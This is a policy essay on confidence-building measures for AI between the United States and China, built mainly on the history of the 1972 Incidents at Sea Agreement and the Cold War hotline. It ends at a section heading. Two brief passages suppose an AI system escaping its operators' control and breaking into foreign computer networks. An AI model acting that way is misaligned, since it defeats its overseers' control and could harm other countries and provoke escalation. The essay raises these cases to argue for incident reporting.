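# Confidence-building measures for AI: between technical exchange and negotiated governance

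## What is a confidence-building measure, and how does it differ from technical exchange and from governance?

A confidence-building measure is an arrangement between states that makes their conduct easier to understand, or their communication more reliable, without limiting the weapons or capabilities they may have. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and agreed on rules for their warships at sea in 1972. The term came into diplomatic use after 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. Governments and researchers now propose similar arrangements for artificial intelligence, mostly for the United States and China.

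*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes arms control as agreements to forgo researching, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. A confidence-building measure restricts none of these activities. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies the distinction to the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Neither would restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and neither includes enforcement or verification. Lonergan concludes that it makes more sense to judge them as confidence-building measures than as a weak form of arms control.

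For AI, the practical question is whether rival states or their experts can meet and use confidence-building measures to reduce risk without fully negotiating what each side may build.

### The main kinds

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) maintains a public repository, *Military confidence building measures*, that lists dozens of measures, including holding joint sporting events and covering the barrels of ships' guns. Most of the measures relevant to AI are of four kinds.

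Communication links give governments a way to reach each other when ordinary diplomacy is too slow. A link can be a hotline between heads of state or just a named official with a telephone number. A United Nations group of experts on cyber security recommended that states identify such contacts, at both the policy and the technical level, for serious incidents.

Notifications are messages that a defined kind of event, such as a missile test, a large military exercise or an accident, is about to happen or has just happened. Some states staff a permanent office, known as a risk reduction centre, to send and receive them. In an AI version, incident notification, one government would promptly tell another about a serious event involving an AI system and share the facts known so far.

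Rules of conduct limit how forces behave near each other, not what forces each side may own. Under the 1972 naval agreement, each side kept all its ships but promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships.

Observation and transparency measures let a rival see what would otherwise be hidden. States invite foreign officers to watch their manoeuvres, or exchange information on budgets, doctrine and unit locations. For AI, a military might publish how it tests autonomous systems before fielding them.

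### How two states that want peace can reach a war

Suppose a warship's captain, under orders to hold a position, turns too sharply and hits a rival's ship. The rival government does not know the captain's orders, so it has to guess quickly whether the captain blundered, exceeded instructions or followed them. If it mistakes an attack for an accident, it could lose the opening hours of a war, so it raises its alert level. The first government, knowing that it ordered no attack, sees forces mobilising for no apparent good reason and raises its own alert level in turn. Each step is defensible, but together they lead to an escalation that neither government wanted.

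The four kinds of measure interrupt this sequence at different points. Rules of conduct make the collision less likely. A notification gives the other side an explanation before it has settled on a guess, and a hotline lets that side ask questions. Observation happens years earlier and gives officers who watch a rival's exercises some idea of what is routine.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, cites false nuclear alarms and mistaken military attacks on civilian airliners as examples of the danger of this kind of misreading. It also gives misperception a prominent role in causing both world wars and the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. That list seems too broad, at least as a case for confidence-building measures, because they can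 do little about a government that has decided to fight. A hotline would not have kept Germany out of Poland in 1939, for example. CNAS considers shared interests necessary for such measures to succeed, and notes that attempts in cyberspace have struggled because the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interests there.

Even when both sides want to avoid war, confidence-building measures can be only partly effective. India and China had several along their disputed Himalayan border, and their troops still fought there in 2020. But both sides generally kept to earlier agreements not to use firearms, which CNAS judges probably reduced the number of deaths.

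AI makes a state's conduct harder to interpret. If an uncrewed vessel fires on a foreign patrol, someone may have ordered it to, or it may have malfunctioned. CNAS raises a less obvious possibility, that the system worked exactly as programmed and still did something no commander would have wanted in that situation. The commander may also be unable to call it back, since one reason to make a vehicle autonomous is to let it keep operating when its communications fail. CNAS wrote this in 2021, partly with the brittle systems of that time in mind. Today's models follow broad instructions far better, but a foreign government still cannot tell who intended the system's action, or whether anyone did.

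The same difficulty arises away from the battlefield. "Loss of control" means that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. If such a system broke into a foreign computer network, the victim might well mistake the intrusion for an attack by a state.

### Three forms of cooperation compared

Confidence-building sits between two other ways for rivals to cooperate. In technical exchange, experts from different countries share research or methods, with no commitment by their governments. In negotiated governance, governments bargain over commitments that limit or oblige them, such as treaties, binding standards or caps on capability.

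The same problem can be the subject of technical exchange, a confidence-building measure or governance. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was one in April 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the company announced that month that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released to the public. Suppose that Washington and Beijing both worry about models that can find such vulnerabilities.

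Researchers from the two countries could meet and compare which hacking tasks they set a model in evaluations, how much help they give it, and what result they would find alarming. Neither side would have to act on what it heard. More ambitiously, the two governments could agree to report serious incidents to each other. For example, if a model in one country escaped its operators' control and entered networks abroad, that country would tell the other. Both could still build whatever models they liked. Or the governments could agree to forbid anyone under their jurisdiction to build a model above a certain level of hacking skill.

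| | Technical exchange | Confidence-building measure | Negotiated governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Researchers and technical officials | Governments, often with their militaries and sometimes with companies | Governments, with lawyers and often legislatures |
| What they promise | Nothing beyond taking part | To inform, to answer, or to behave predictably | To forgo or to do something of substance |
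| Who checks compliance | Nobody | Usually nobody, though some measures include inspections | Inspectors or other agreed means, if the deal is to last |
| What a breach costs | An invitation to the next meeting | Reputation, and the other side's trust in the channel | Legal or political penalties, and the other side's release from its own promise |
| AI example | Comparing evaluation methods | Reporting serious incidents | Capping a capability |

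The row on checking accounts for much of the difference in difficulty. If a government reports an incident and its rival stays silent, it suffers some embarrassment, but if it honours a cap and its rival cheats, it falls behind in a technology that both regard as decisive. CNAS sees this danger even in a formal code of conduct for military AI, if a state cuts back its own programmes because it believes others are complying.

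Breaking a voluntary promise still has consequences. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas finds that states come to expect compliance with voluntary practices and react sternly when a state abruptly abandons a long-standing one. But the consequences may be too mild to ensure compliance. States in the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit yearly forms about their laboratories and vaccine plants, but submissions have been scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but Puscas reports that unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent obstacle.

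MacCarthy and Schonander describe a debate among American commentators in the summer of 2026 over which of these forms the new US-China talks on AI should take. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thought the talks might produce a crisis management mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious. They wanted technical experts from government agencies to share testing and mitigation methods regularly, without making either side's actions conditional on the other's. They would put off red lines until this contact had restored a minimum of trust.

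### Where the borders blur

Most confidence-building measures are voluntary and non-binding, and both Lonergan and Puscas describe them that way, but some are binding, so legal force doesn't reliably identify them. *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security* (Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph, 1993) includes the Open Skies Treaty, a binding agreement under which members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact accepted observation flights over their territory. It also includes the Stockholm accord of 1986, which made on-site inspection of large exercises mandatory.

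Governance can also be voluntary. In 2019 a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, meeting under a UN convention, adopted eleven guiding principles with no legal force. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, this was not a formal agreement, because each country had its own reasons for the policy and neither made it conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

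The border with arms control is harder to draw. UNODA's repository has a category of "constraint" measures, which includes reducing the number of troops near a sensitive region and restricting the number of weapons in use. Puscas also includes constraints in her typology, but observes that states have adopted them less often in multilateral talks than measures for sharing information or cooperating. On the narrower definition, a ceiling on weapons is governance even if it is called a confidence-building measure. It seems more useful to ask what a state gives up. An arrangement is confidence-building if the state only has to share information, answer questions or let others observe, and governance if the state has to do without something it could otherwise build or own. Rules of conduct are close to the line because they impose prohibitions, but only on behaviour.

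*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how easily the categories overlap. It proposes a limit on AI capabilities, which is about as far toward governance as a proposal can go. Yet the possible path it outlines begins with a stage of "initial transparency and confidence building" between the United States and China, which already includes a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Countries that make this pledge give up an option in war, a much bigger commitment than agreeing to report an accident.

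### Who meets, and why organisers favour the middle

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that runs many such meetings, defines Track 1 as official diplomacy between governments, Track 1.5 as less formal talks between officials and private experts, and Track 2 as talks among private experts alone. In practice, the labels are loose. Pacific Forum (2024), which ran a long Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons between Americans and Chinese, acknowledges that people often disagree about the definitions. A US defence agency paid for nearly all of that dialogue, and the Chinese partners were think tanks with ties to the army and the foreign ministry.

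The three forms of cooperation differ in what the parties promise, while tracks differ in who takes part, so a dialogue's track does not determine its form. Officials at a Track 1 meeting may only exchange testing methods, and private experts at a Track 2 meeting may draft a detailed confidence-building measure that they have no power to adopt. Around 2020, according to DefenseScoop (2024), American and Chinese experts in a Track 2 dialogue were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Americans took a while to realize that the Chinese defined such weapons differently.

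Governments risk little in unofficial talks because the talks bind nobody. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman describes seven years of Track 2 talks on AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and says that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. According to CNAS, talks that commit countries to nothing carry little risk, but their possible benefits are limited for the same reason.

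This helps explain why people who organise meetings between officials, experts or companies from rival blocs so often aim at confidence-building. Technical exchange alone gives them little evidence that a government has changed its behaviour, and a capability cap is probably more than any meeting they could host would achieve. But experts can draft an incident report form or a contact-point arrangement in private, and governments can adopt it later. Shoker and colleagues add that such measures need fewer parties and less bargaining than treaties, that states reluctant to stake their full credibility may still join, and that the parties can revise or discard the measures as the technology changes. The parties do not need to trust each other or even want the same thing. Krepon and colleagues ask only that each party see some value in a step and that the step not add to existing hostility. They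 point out that Israel and Syria accepted aerial monitoring without having diplomatic relations.

A little evidence suggests that states feel the same pull. At a workshop in May 2024, Puscas asked delegates from a range of countries to score possible AI measures for political acceptability, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Track 2 exchanges averaged 3.5 and regular military-to-military talks about escalation 3.4. A new international mechanism for AI safety averaged 2.8, and a formal UN expert group on confidence-building for AI came last at 2.5. Puscas calls the results illustrative because the sample was small, and some delegates may have scored the last two low simply because they did not want to staff more meetings.

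Cold War governments owned their ships and missiles, so they could promise to report on them. But private companies develop most frontier AI models, and a government may learn of an incident only if a company tells it. Shoker and colleagues argue that many confidence-building measures for AI will therefore need the participation of developers as well as states.

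## What did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement achieve, and does it transfer to the United States and China?

On 25 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, or Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their warships. It still applied to the American and Russian navies in 2023. Since the 1990s, American officers and scholars have argued over whether the United States should sign a similar agreement with China.

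### How the two navies came to talk

For about fifteen years after 1945, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mostly in the air, because American planes gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and for a time inside it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites an estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in these encounters. In the 1960s the danger shifted to the sea, as the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that could follow American fleets around the world. Pete Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who teaches law at the Naval War College, writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) that both sides buzzed ships with aircraft, aimed weapons at each other, shone searchlights into ships' bridges and "shouldered" each other's ships, or deliberately bumped their hulls.

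In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days, while the Walker was trying to keep them away from the carrier USS Hornet. (Pedrozo dates the collisions to 1968.) In *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, Griffiths (2010) reports only dents and damaged guardrails, and thinks the collisions were probably accidental. The political reaction was out of proportion to the damage. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted future orders to American captains to include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet navy, replied that it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

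The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. That May, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber making another close pass of the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo counts the crash among the events that led to the agreement. Because it happened after the American offer, it at most gave the Soviet government one more reason to accept, which it did not do until November 1970.

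It is not fully clear why Moscow changed its mind. Redden and Saunders think the biggest reason was probably fear of escalation, which grew in both governments once large fleets were operating close together. A Soviet exercise in 1970 involved over 200 vessels. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders in Moscow doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity and ship-handling skill for close encounters. By then the Soviet Union had its own intelligence ships and aircraft off the American coast, which were as exposed to harassment as the American ones. Relations between the two governments were also improving in general.

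Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, explains that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, one in Moscow in October 1971 and one in Washington the following May, because they treated the matter as practical and avoided political attention. They did have a political deadline, because in the week of the first session the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow. David Winkler, a naval historian, recalls in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the deputy head of the American delegation took this to mean they had a deal, since leaders like to have something to sign at summits. Gorshkov and the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement at the Moscow summit.

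### What the navies promised, and what they left out

Most of the agreement is about seamanship. Ships near each other had to keep well clear, and to stay out of the way of formations and of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship could still shadow another, but only from far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Captains had to use recognised international signals when manoeuvring close together, and to signal when submarines were exercising nearby. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots had to approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution, and could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

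The agreement also created some routine contact. Each side would give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions at sea that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints about incidents would go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, so the navies could deal with each other directly. Delegations would meet once a year to review how the agreement was working. At the first review, in May 1973, the two sides agreed on a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. That year they also worked out a special set of signals for captains to tell each other what they were about to do.

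The agreement sets no fixed distances of approach. The Soviet side wanted them, but the American side refused, preferring that captains follow the general rules for avoiding collisions. Richard Moss of the Naval War College, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, argues that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. They have never settled it, and in 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet still complained that the agreement specified no distance. Pedrozo approves of the American refusal because he fears that a rival could use a minimum distance to squeeze out surveillance altogether. But American rules of engagement oblige a captain to act in self-defence against demonstrated hostile intent, and Moss asks when, without a fixed distance, a fast, low pass by an attack aircraft demonstrates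 such intent. Radar and satellite positioning have made distances easy to measure, and he thinks it may now be time to specify them.

The agreement also applied only to the high seas, so it did not settle what a warship could do in territorial waters, within a few miles of the other country's coast.

### Did incidents fall, and was it the agreement?

The usual evidence that the agreement worked is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo gives these figures, citing only a 2009 essay by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral who was calling for a similar agreement with China. No underlying count has been found. Other accounts also describe a decline but give no numbers. Winkler, in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes that incidents dropped substantially in the first decade, and John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and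 early 1970s. It seems reasonable to believe that incidents fell sharply without relying on the figures, especially since it is unclear what counts as one incident. In April 1980, American officials complained of eight episodes around a single ship in about two weeks, which a yearly total could count as one incident or eight.

The agreement faced an early test in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between the two navies and gives the agreement part of the credit. This is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because the nearby war gave the captains strong reason to be careful anyway.

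The 1980 dispute involved USS Harlan County, a landing ship that the Americans had sent to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes the argument that followed in Washington. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. Cifrino's argument prevailed, and the Americans went to Moscow but turned down the customary lavish outings. Their offended hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

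In 1983 Lehman told reporters that the agreement had worked very well. He said that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Americans had also changed how their aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman was speaking for one of the two navies, so the specific changes he described on both sides are better evidence than his general praise. A harder test came that September, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships began to obstruct the American and Japanese recovery operation. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the Americans invoked the agreement and told the Soviets to cut it out, "and they did."

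The obvious alternative explanation for the decline is détente, the easing of US-Soviet relations in the early 1970s, and some evidence supports it. Redden and Saunders report that maritime incidents fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, when there was no agreement, and rose again in 1970. The Soviet navy could evidently reduce harassment when it wanted to. By 1972 the Soviet government was friendly enough to sign an agreement, so its navy might have behaved better even without one.

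But détente was over by 1980, and the agreement remained in force. If détente alone had reduced incidents, they should have climbed back to the level of the 1960s, and Lehman's 1985 remark suggests that they had not. The reviews also continued while other contacts between the two militaries stopped, with a single delay of about six months in 1985 after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. The agreement probably did reduce incidents, by giving each navy a way to get particular practices stopped. It is unclear how much of the decline it explains, because the fear of nuclear escalation also lasted through the 1980s and gave both sides a reason for restraint regardless of the agreement. An Air University review of Winkler's book concludes from his history that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it.

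The agreement was less useful against a government that had decided to provoke. In February 1988 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron sailed through waters that the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea, asserting the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross a country's territorial sea peacefully. Moscow held that warships needed permission, and two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships. Griffiths still counts the case as a qualified success because the captains could speak to each other during it, the damage was slight, and admirals discussed it frankly at the annual review four months later. In September 1989 the two governments issued a joint statement that warships have this right without notice or authorisation. Moss attributes that statement more to the law of the sea than to the 1972 agreement, but the annual review seems to have helped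 the governments reach it.

Russian behaviour after 2014 is less encouraging. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In November 2017, only four months after the two navies had held a review, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. The navies met again in May 2021, in Moscow, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

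### Similar rules with China, and a worse record

China provides a rough comparison, since its armed forces have accepted many of the same rules in stages. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up yearly talks on safety. The Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because of their Cold War associations. The agreement contained no signals and no detailed rules of conduct. Redden and Saunders find that the Americans wanted procedures for keeping ships and aircraft apart, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

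On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3, a US Navy reconnaissance plane, about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days, and Beijing at first did not answer American calls. Griffiths found no sign that the 1998 agreement helped prevent or resolve the crisis. The two militaries later discussed the collision under the agreement, at meetings in Guam and Beijing, but other military contacts stopped for more than a year.

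In March 2009, three Chinese government vessels and two civilian ones surrounded USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. According to Pedrozo, the civilian vessels tried to snag the cable the Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency halt. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within 90 feet of another surveillance ship, USNS Victorious.

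The missing rules came in 2014. That April, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao, China, reaffirmed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of ship-to-ship signals. In November, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour that borrowed from the 1972 agreement, including its language against simulated attacks. Ten months later, they added an annex on encounters between aircraft.

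| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Navy chiefs, on behalf of their governments' leaders | Defence ministries |
| Status of the rules | An agreement between the two states | Voluntary understandings |
| Simulated attacks | Forbidden from 1972 | To be avoided, under the 2014 memorandum |
| Signals between captains | A special set from 1973 | The multilateral code reaffirmed in 2014 |
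| Regular review | Every year | Every year, with working groups |
| In bad times | Reviews continued, one of them late | China has broken off talks several times |
| Surveillance off the coast | Both sides did it, outside territorial waters | China objects to it within 200 nautical miles |

Dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces have continued anyway. Winkler's 2023 article mentions a Chinese fighter's recent close approach to an American B-52 bomber. It also cites Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, who believed that Chinese crews were under orders to be more aggressive. This suggests that something other than its wording made the 1972 agreement work, since that wording has done less between the United States and China.

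Redden and Saunders concluded in 2012 that existing rules were good enough and that China was breaking them selectively. The dispute is over military surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and other resources. The United States regards this surveillance as routine and legal, and China regards it as hostile and illegal. China harasses American surveillance missions to make them riskier, in the hope that the United States will conduct fewer of them. Redden and Saunders compare this to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", which applies pressure through the possibility of an accident. Safety rules are a poor remedy for this, because a state that uses the risk of collision as leverage would lose that leverage by following them.

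### Pedrozo's objections and the case for an agreement

Pedrozo gave six reasons in 2012 why the United States should not sign an agreement with China like the 1972 one. He was answering several American admirals and academics who wanted such an agreement, including Timothy Keating, who had suggested it in 2007 shortly before he took command of US forces in the Pacific.

One objection to a similar agreement with China was that the Chinese navy, unlike the Soviet navy, was not a global force, and an agreement would treat it as an equal and perhaps help it win a larger budget. Pedrozo pointed out that the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none. China has since put three into service, so this objection is now much weaker. An American who took part in the reviews with the Soviets, however, believed that their navy worked to preserve the agreement because it valued the prestige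 of dealing directly with the US Navy. Redden and Saunders doubt that prestige would have the same effect on the Chinese navy, which gains standing at home by confronting the Americans.

Pedrozo also argues that a Cold War agreement would cast the relationship as hostile, even though encounters with the Chinese navy were less intense than those with the Soviets had been and had become rarer since 2001. This argument was fair in 2012 but is hard to maintain today, because both governments have now signed rules taken partly from the Cold War text and American commanders complain of growing aggression.

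He also objects that China does not keep its word. He cites its research in Japanese waters without the notice required by a 2001 agreement, and its use of force against Vietnamese fishing boats despite a 2002 declaration of restraint in the South China Sea. If true, this would be a good argument against a treaty that depended on trust, but it is a weaker one against a procedure for handling violations. The Soviets violated the 1972 agreement too, and an American diplomat who attended reviews in the 1980s saw a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken it and promise to punish the pilot.

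Another objection is that new rules are unnecessary. The modern international regulations for preventing collisions at sea came into force in 1977, five years after the agreement, and Admiral Gary Roughead thought them adequate for dealing with China when he was head of the US Navy. Redden and Saunders agree that the rules are sufficient at sea, but find those for military aircraft thinner. Proponents mostly do not dispute this, but they want an agreement with more authority behind it. Winkler proposes one signed on behalf of the two leaders, because the Chinese government has several times ordered its defence ministry to break off contacts that the ministry had agreed to, usually over Taiwan. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, written after a close encounter involving the destroyer USS Decatur, argues for replacing voluntary understandings with a binding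 agreement, partly because this would force the two sides to face their different readings of terms such as "due regard" and "peaceful purposes".

Pedrozo wants to avoid this. He expects Beijing to use any negotiation to extract concessions on surveillance, starting with minimum distances like those the Soviets had requested, then fewer flights and voyages, and eventually none. American and Soviet negotiators could leave such questions aside because both navies wanted to sail and spy freely on the high seas. With China, the legal dispute causes most of the encounters. This seems to be Pedrozo's best argument, although it counts more against reopening the rules than against making a stronger formal commitment to the existing ones.

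Pedrozo's remaining objection is that an agreement between navies would not cover the ships responsible for most of the interference. Between 2005 and 2009 these mostly belonged to China's maritime and fisheries agencies, and after that they were mostly cargo ships and fishing boats that appeared to be acting for the government. The 1973 protocol protected non-military ships from mock attacks but placed no duties on them. A wider agreement could cover government agencies, at least in principle, but Pedrozo doubts that even one between the two governments would have prevented the Impeccable incident. A government that uses fishing boats so that it can deny involvement is unlikely to sign an agreement that makes it responsible for them.

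Griffiths gives a different reason to try. He sees the 1972 agreement as a way to manage confrontations safely, including deliberate ones, without settling the underlying dispute. In his view, both sides could keep disagreeing about surveillance while their captains talked on the spot and their admirals reviewed the details afterwards. The United States and China now have many of these arrangements on paper, so the question is how well they use them.

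### The maritime talks in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have held their maritime military talks intermittently. China suspended them in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military channels when he met President Biden in November 2023. The South China Morning Post reported a round of talks in Qingdao a year later. According to Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*, the two militaries met in April 2025, for the first time in President Trump's second term, and again that November.

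Both planned meetings took place in 2026. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted the first in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May and described it as a discussion between operators about reducing unsafe encounters. The US delegation included the Coast Guard, but the command named only the People's Liberation Army on the Chinese side, not the civilian agencies that worried Pedrozo. According to the Chinese navy's account in The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, the two sides agreed that good communication helps front-line troops act professionally and avoid misperception.

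The second meeting, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed the past year's conduct under the 2014 memorandum. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides exchanged ideas on topics for 2027, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that they agreed on an agenda. Neither gives the number of unsafe encounters or mentions any change of practice. Soviet and American reviews were private too, so the lack of public detail doesn't prove that nothing happened. But officers later described specific practices that had stopped in the Soviet case, and no comparable account has come out of the talks with China so far.

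### What helped in 1972

The most important condition was probably that both sides were exposed. Each had ships and aircraft near the other's forces, so restraint protected its own crews. The Soviet Union also had a large merchant fleet that its navy could not protect everywhere. China had much less to lose in 2012, when most encounters were close to its coast and it could not match American surveillance. Redden and Saunders expected this to change over the following 10 to 15 years, as the Chinese navy operated farther from home. They also noted that Chinese survey ships were already working in Japan's economic zone, where China wanted the freedom it denied the Americans in its own.

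It also helped that violations were easy to see. If a ship cut across another's bow, both crews knew it, and either navy could document it for the next review. Violations may be harder to see under proposals to copy the agreement for autonomous systems. But too much publicity can do harm. The US Navy had a special stamp for papers that only the two sides would see, and Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying today, when the video may be on social media before the navies have spoken.

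The delegates who met to review the agreement were sailors. Before the first review, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation not to posture or hunt for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. Griffiths argues that mariners share a professional culture that lets them speak more frankly than diplomats can. During a fisheries dispute in 1994 and 1995, Canadian and Spanish admirals who knew each other through NATO stayed in almost constant contact while their warships faced off. But professional contact is of limited use if one side's officers must clear every operational question with political superiors, and Redden and Saunders found that China would not separate operational questions from political ones.

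Finally, Washington and Moscow broadly agreed about what navies could do on the high seas. The worst collision of the agreement's later years happened in Soviet territorial waters, where they disagreed about what navies could do. The pattern with China is similar. Its navy behaved professionally alongside the Americans on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden, while confrontations continued in the waters China claims. Redden and Saunders see the legal arguments as tools of a deeper political and military contest, so the two countries may find it hard to agree on the law through legal argument alone. But states change their reading of the law when their interests change. Pedrozo himself thinks China may come to accept foreign military activity in exclusive economic zones as its own navy operates farther from home, much as the Soviet Union changed its position on innocent passage in 1989.

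## What can crisis hotlines do, and why do calls go unanswered?

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and still have it. The United States and China have had a link between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. But Beijing has repeatedly left American calls unanswered when relations were at their worst, mainly for reasons other than faulty equipment.

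### The Cuban crisis and the first link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no quick way to reach each other. Messages took many hours to arrive, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled that his embassy gave its cables to a Western Union messenger and could only hope that he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. Khrushchev once replied to Kennedy over Radio Moscow because the normal channels were too slow.

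People had been suggesting a direct link between Washington and Moscow since at least 1958. In 1962 both governments included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties, but the Soviet government would not adopt it separately from the rest of its programme. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a link again, in a paper on accidental war whose several measures could be adopted together or one at a time. Moscow surprised Washington by accepting the link in April 1963, and they signed an agreement on 20 June. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward in arms control", although it did not limit any weapons.

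Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the link used teleprinters, machines that send and print typed text, and it was never a red telephone. The main circuit was a cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient, so the Soviet Union gave the Americans four sets of Cyrillic machines and received four sets of English ones. The Soviets bought their encoding machines from the United States. Each side made the keys for encoding its own messages. The Americans gave theirs to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviets gave theirs to the American embassy in Moscow.

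Text had several advantages over speech. Interpreters make mistakes in a tense live conversation, and leaders may say things in anger that they would not write. A typed message gives the recipient the exact words and some time to consult advisers. The historian Bernd Greiner, in DW's *Ukraine war*, adds that the superpowers wanted to prevent eavesdropping, which was possible on a telephone. A spy could presumably have tapped the cable too, but would have intercepted only coded messages.

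Both sides tested the link every hour. Vergun (2013), in *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, interviewed Glenn Nordin, who worked as a translator at the Pentagon end from 1963 to 1966. Each American team had two translators and a teleprinter operator. The test messages had to exercise the machines without offending anyone or looking like propaganda, so Nordin sent passages from a geography schoolbook. The precautions were useful, because a Finnish farmer once cut the cable with his plough. The two governments have since upgraded the link, adding satellites in 1978, fax machines by 1986 and email in 2008.

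### How leaders used it in 1967 and afterwards

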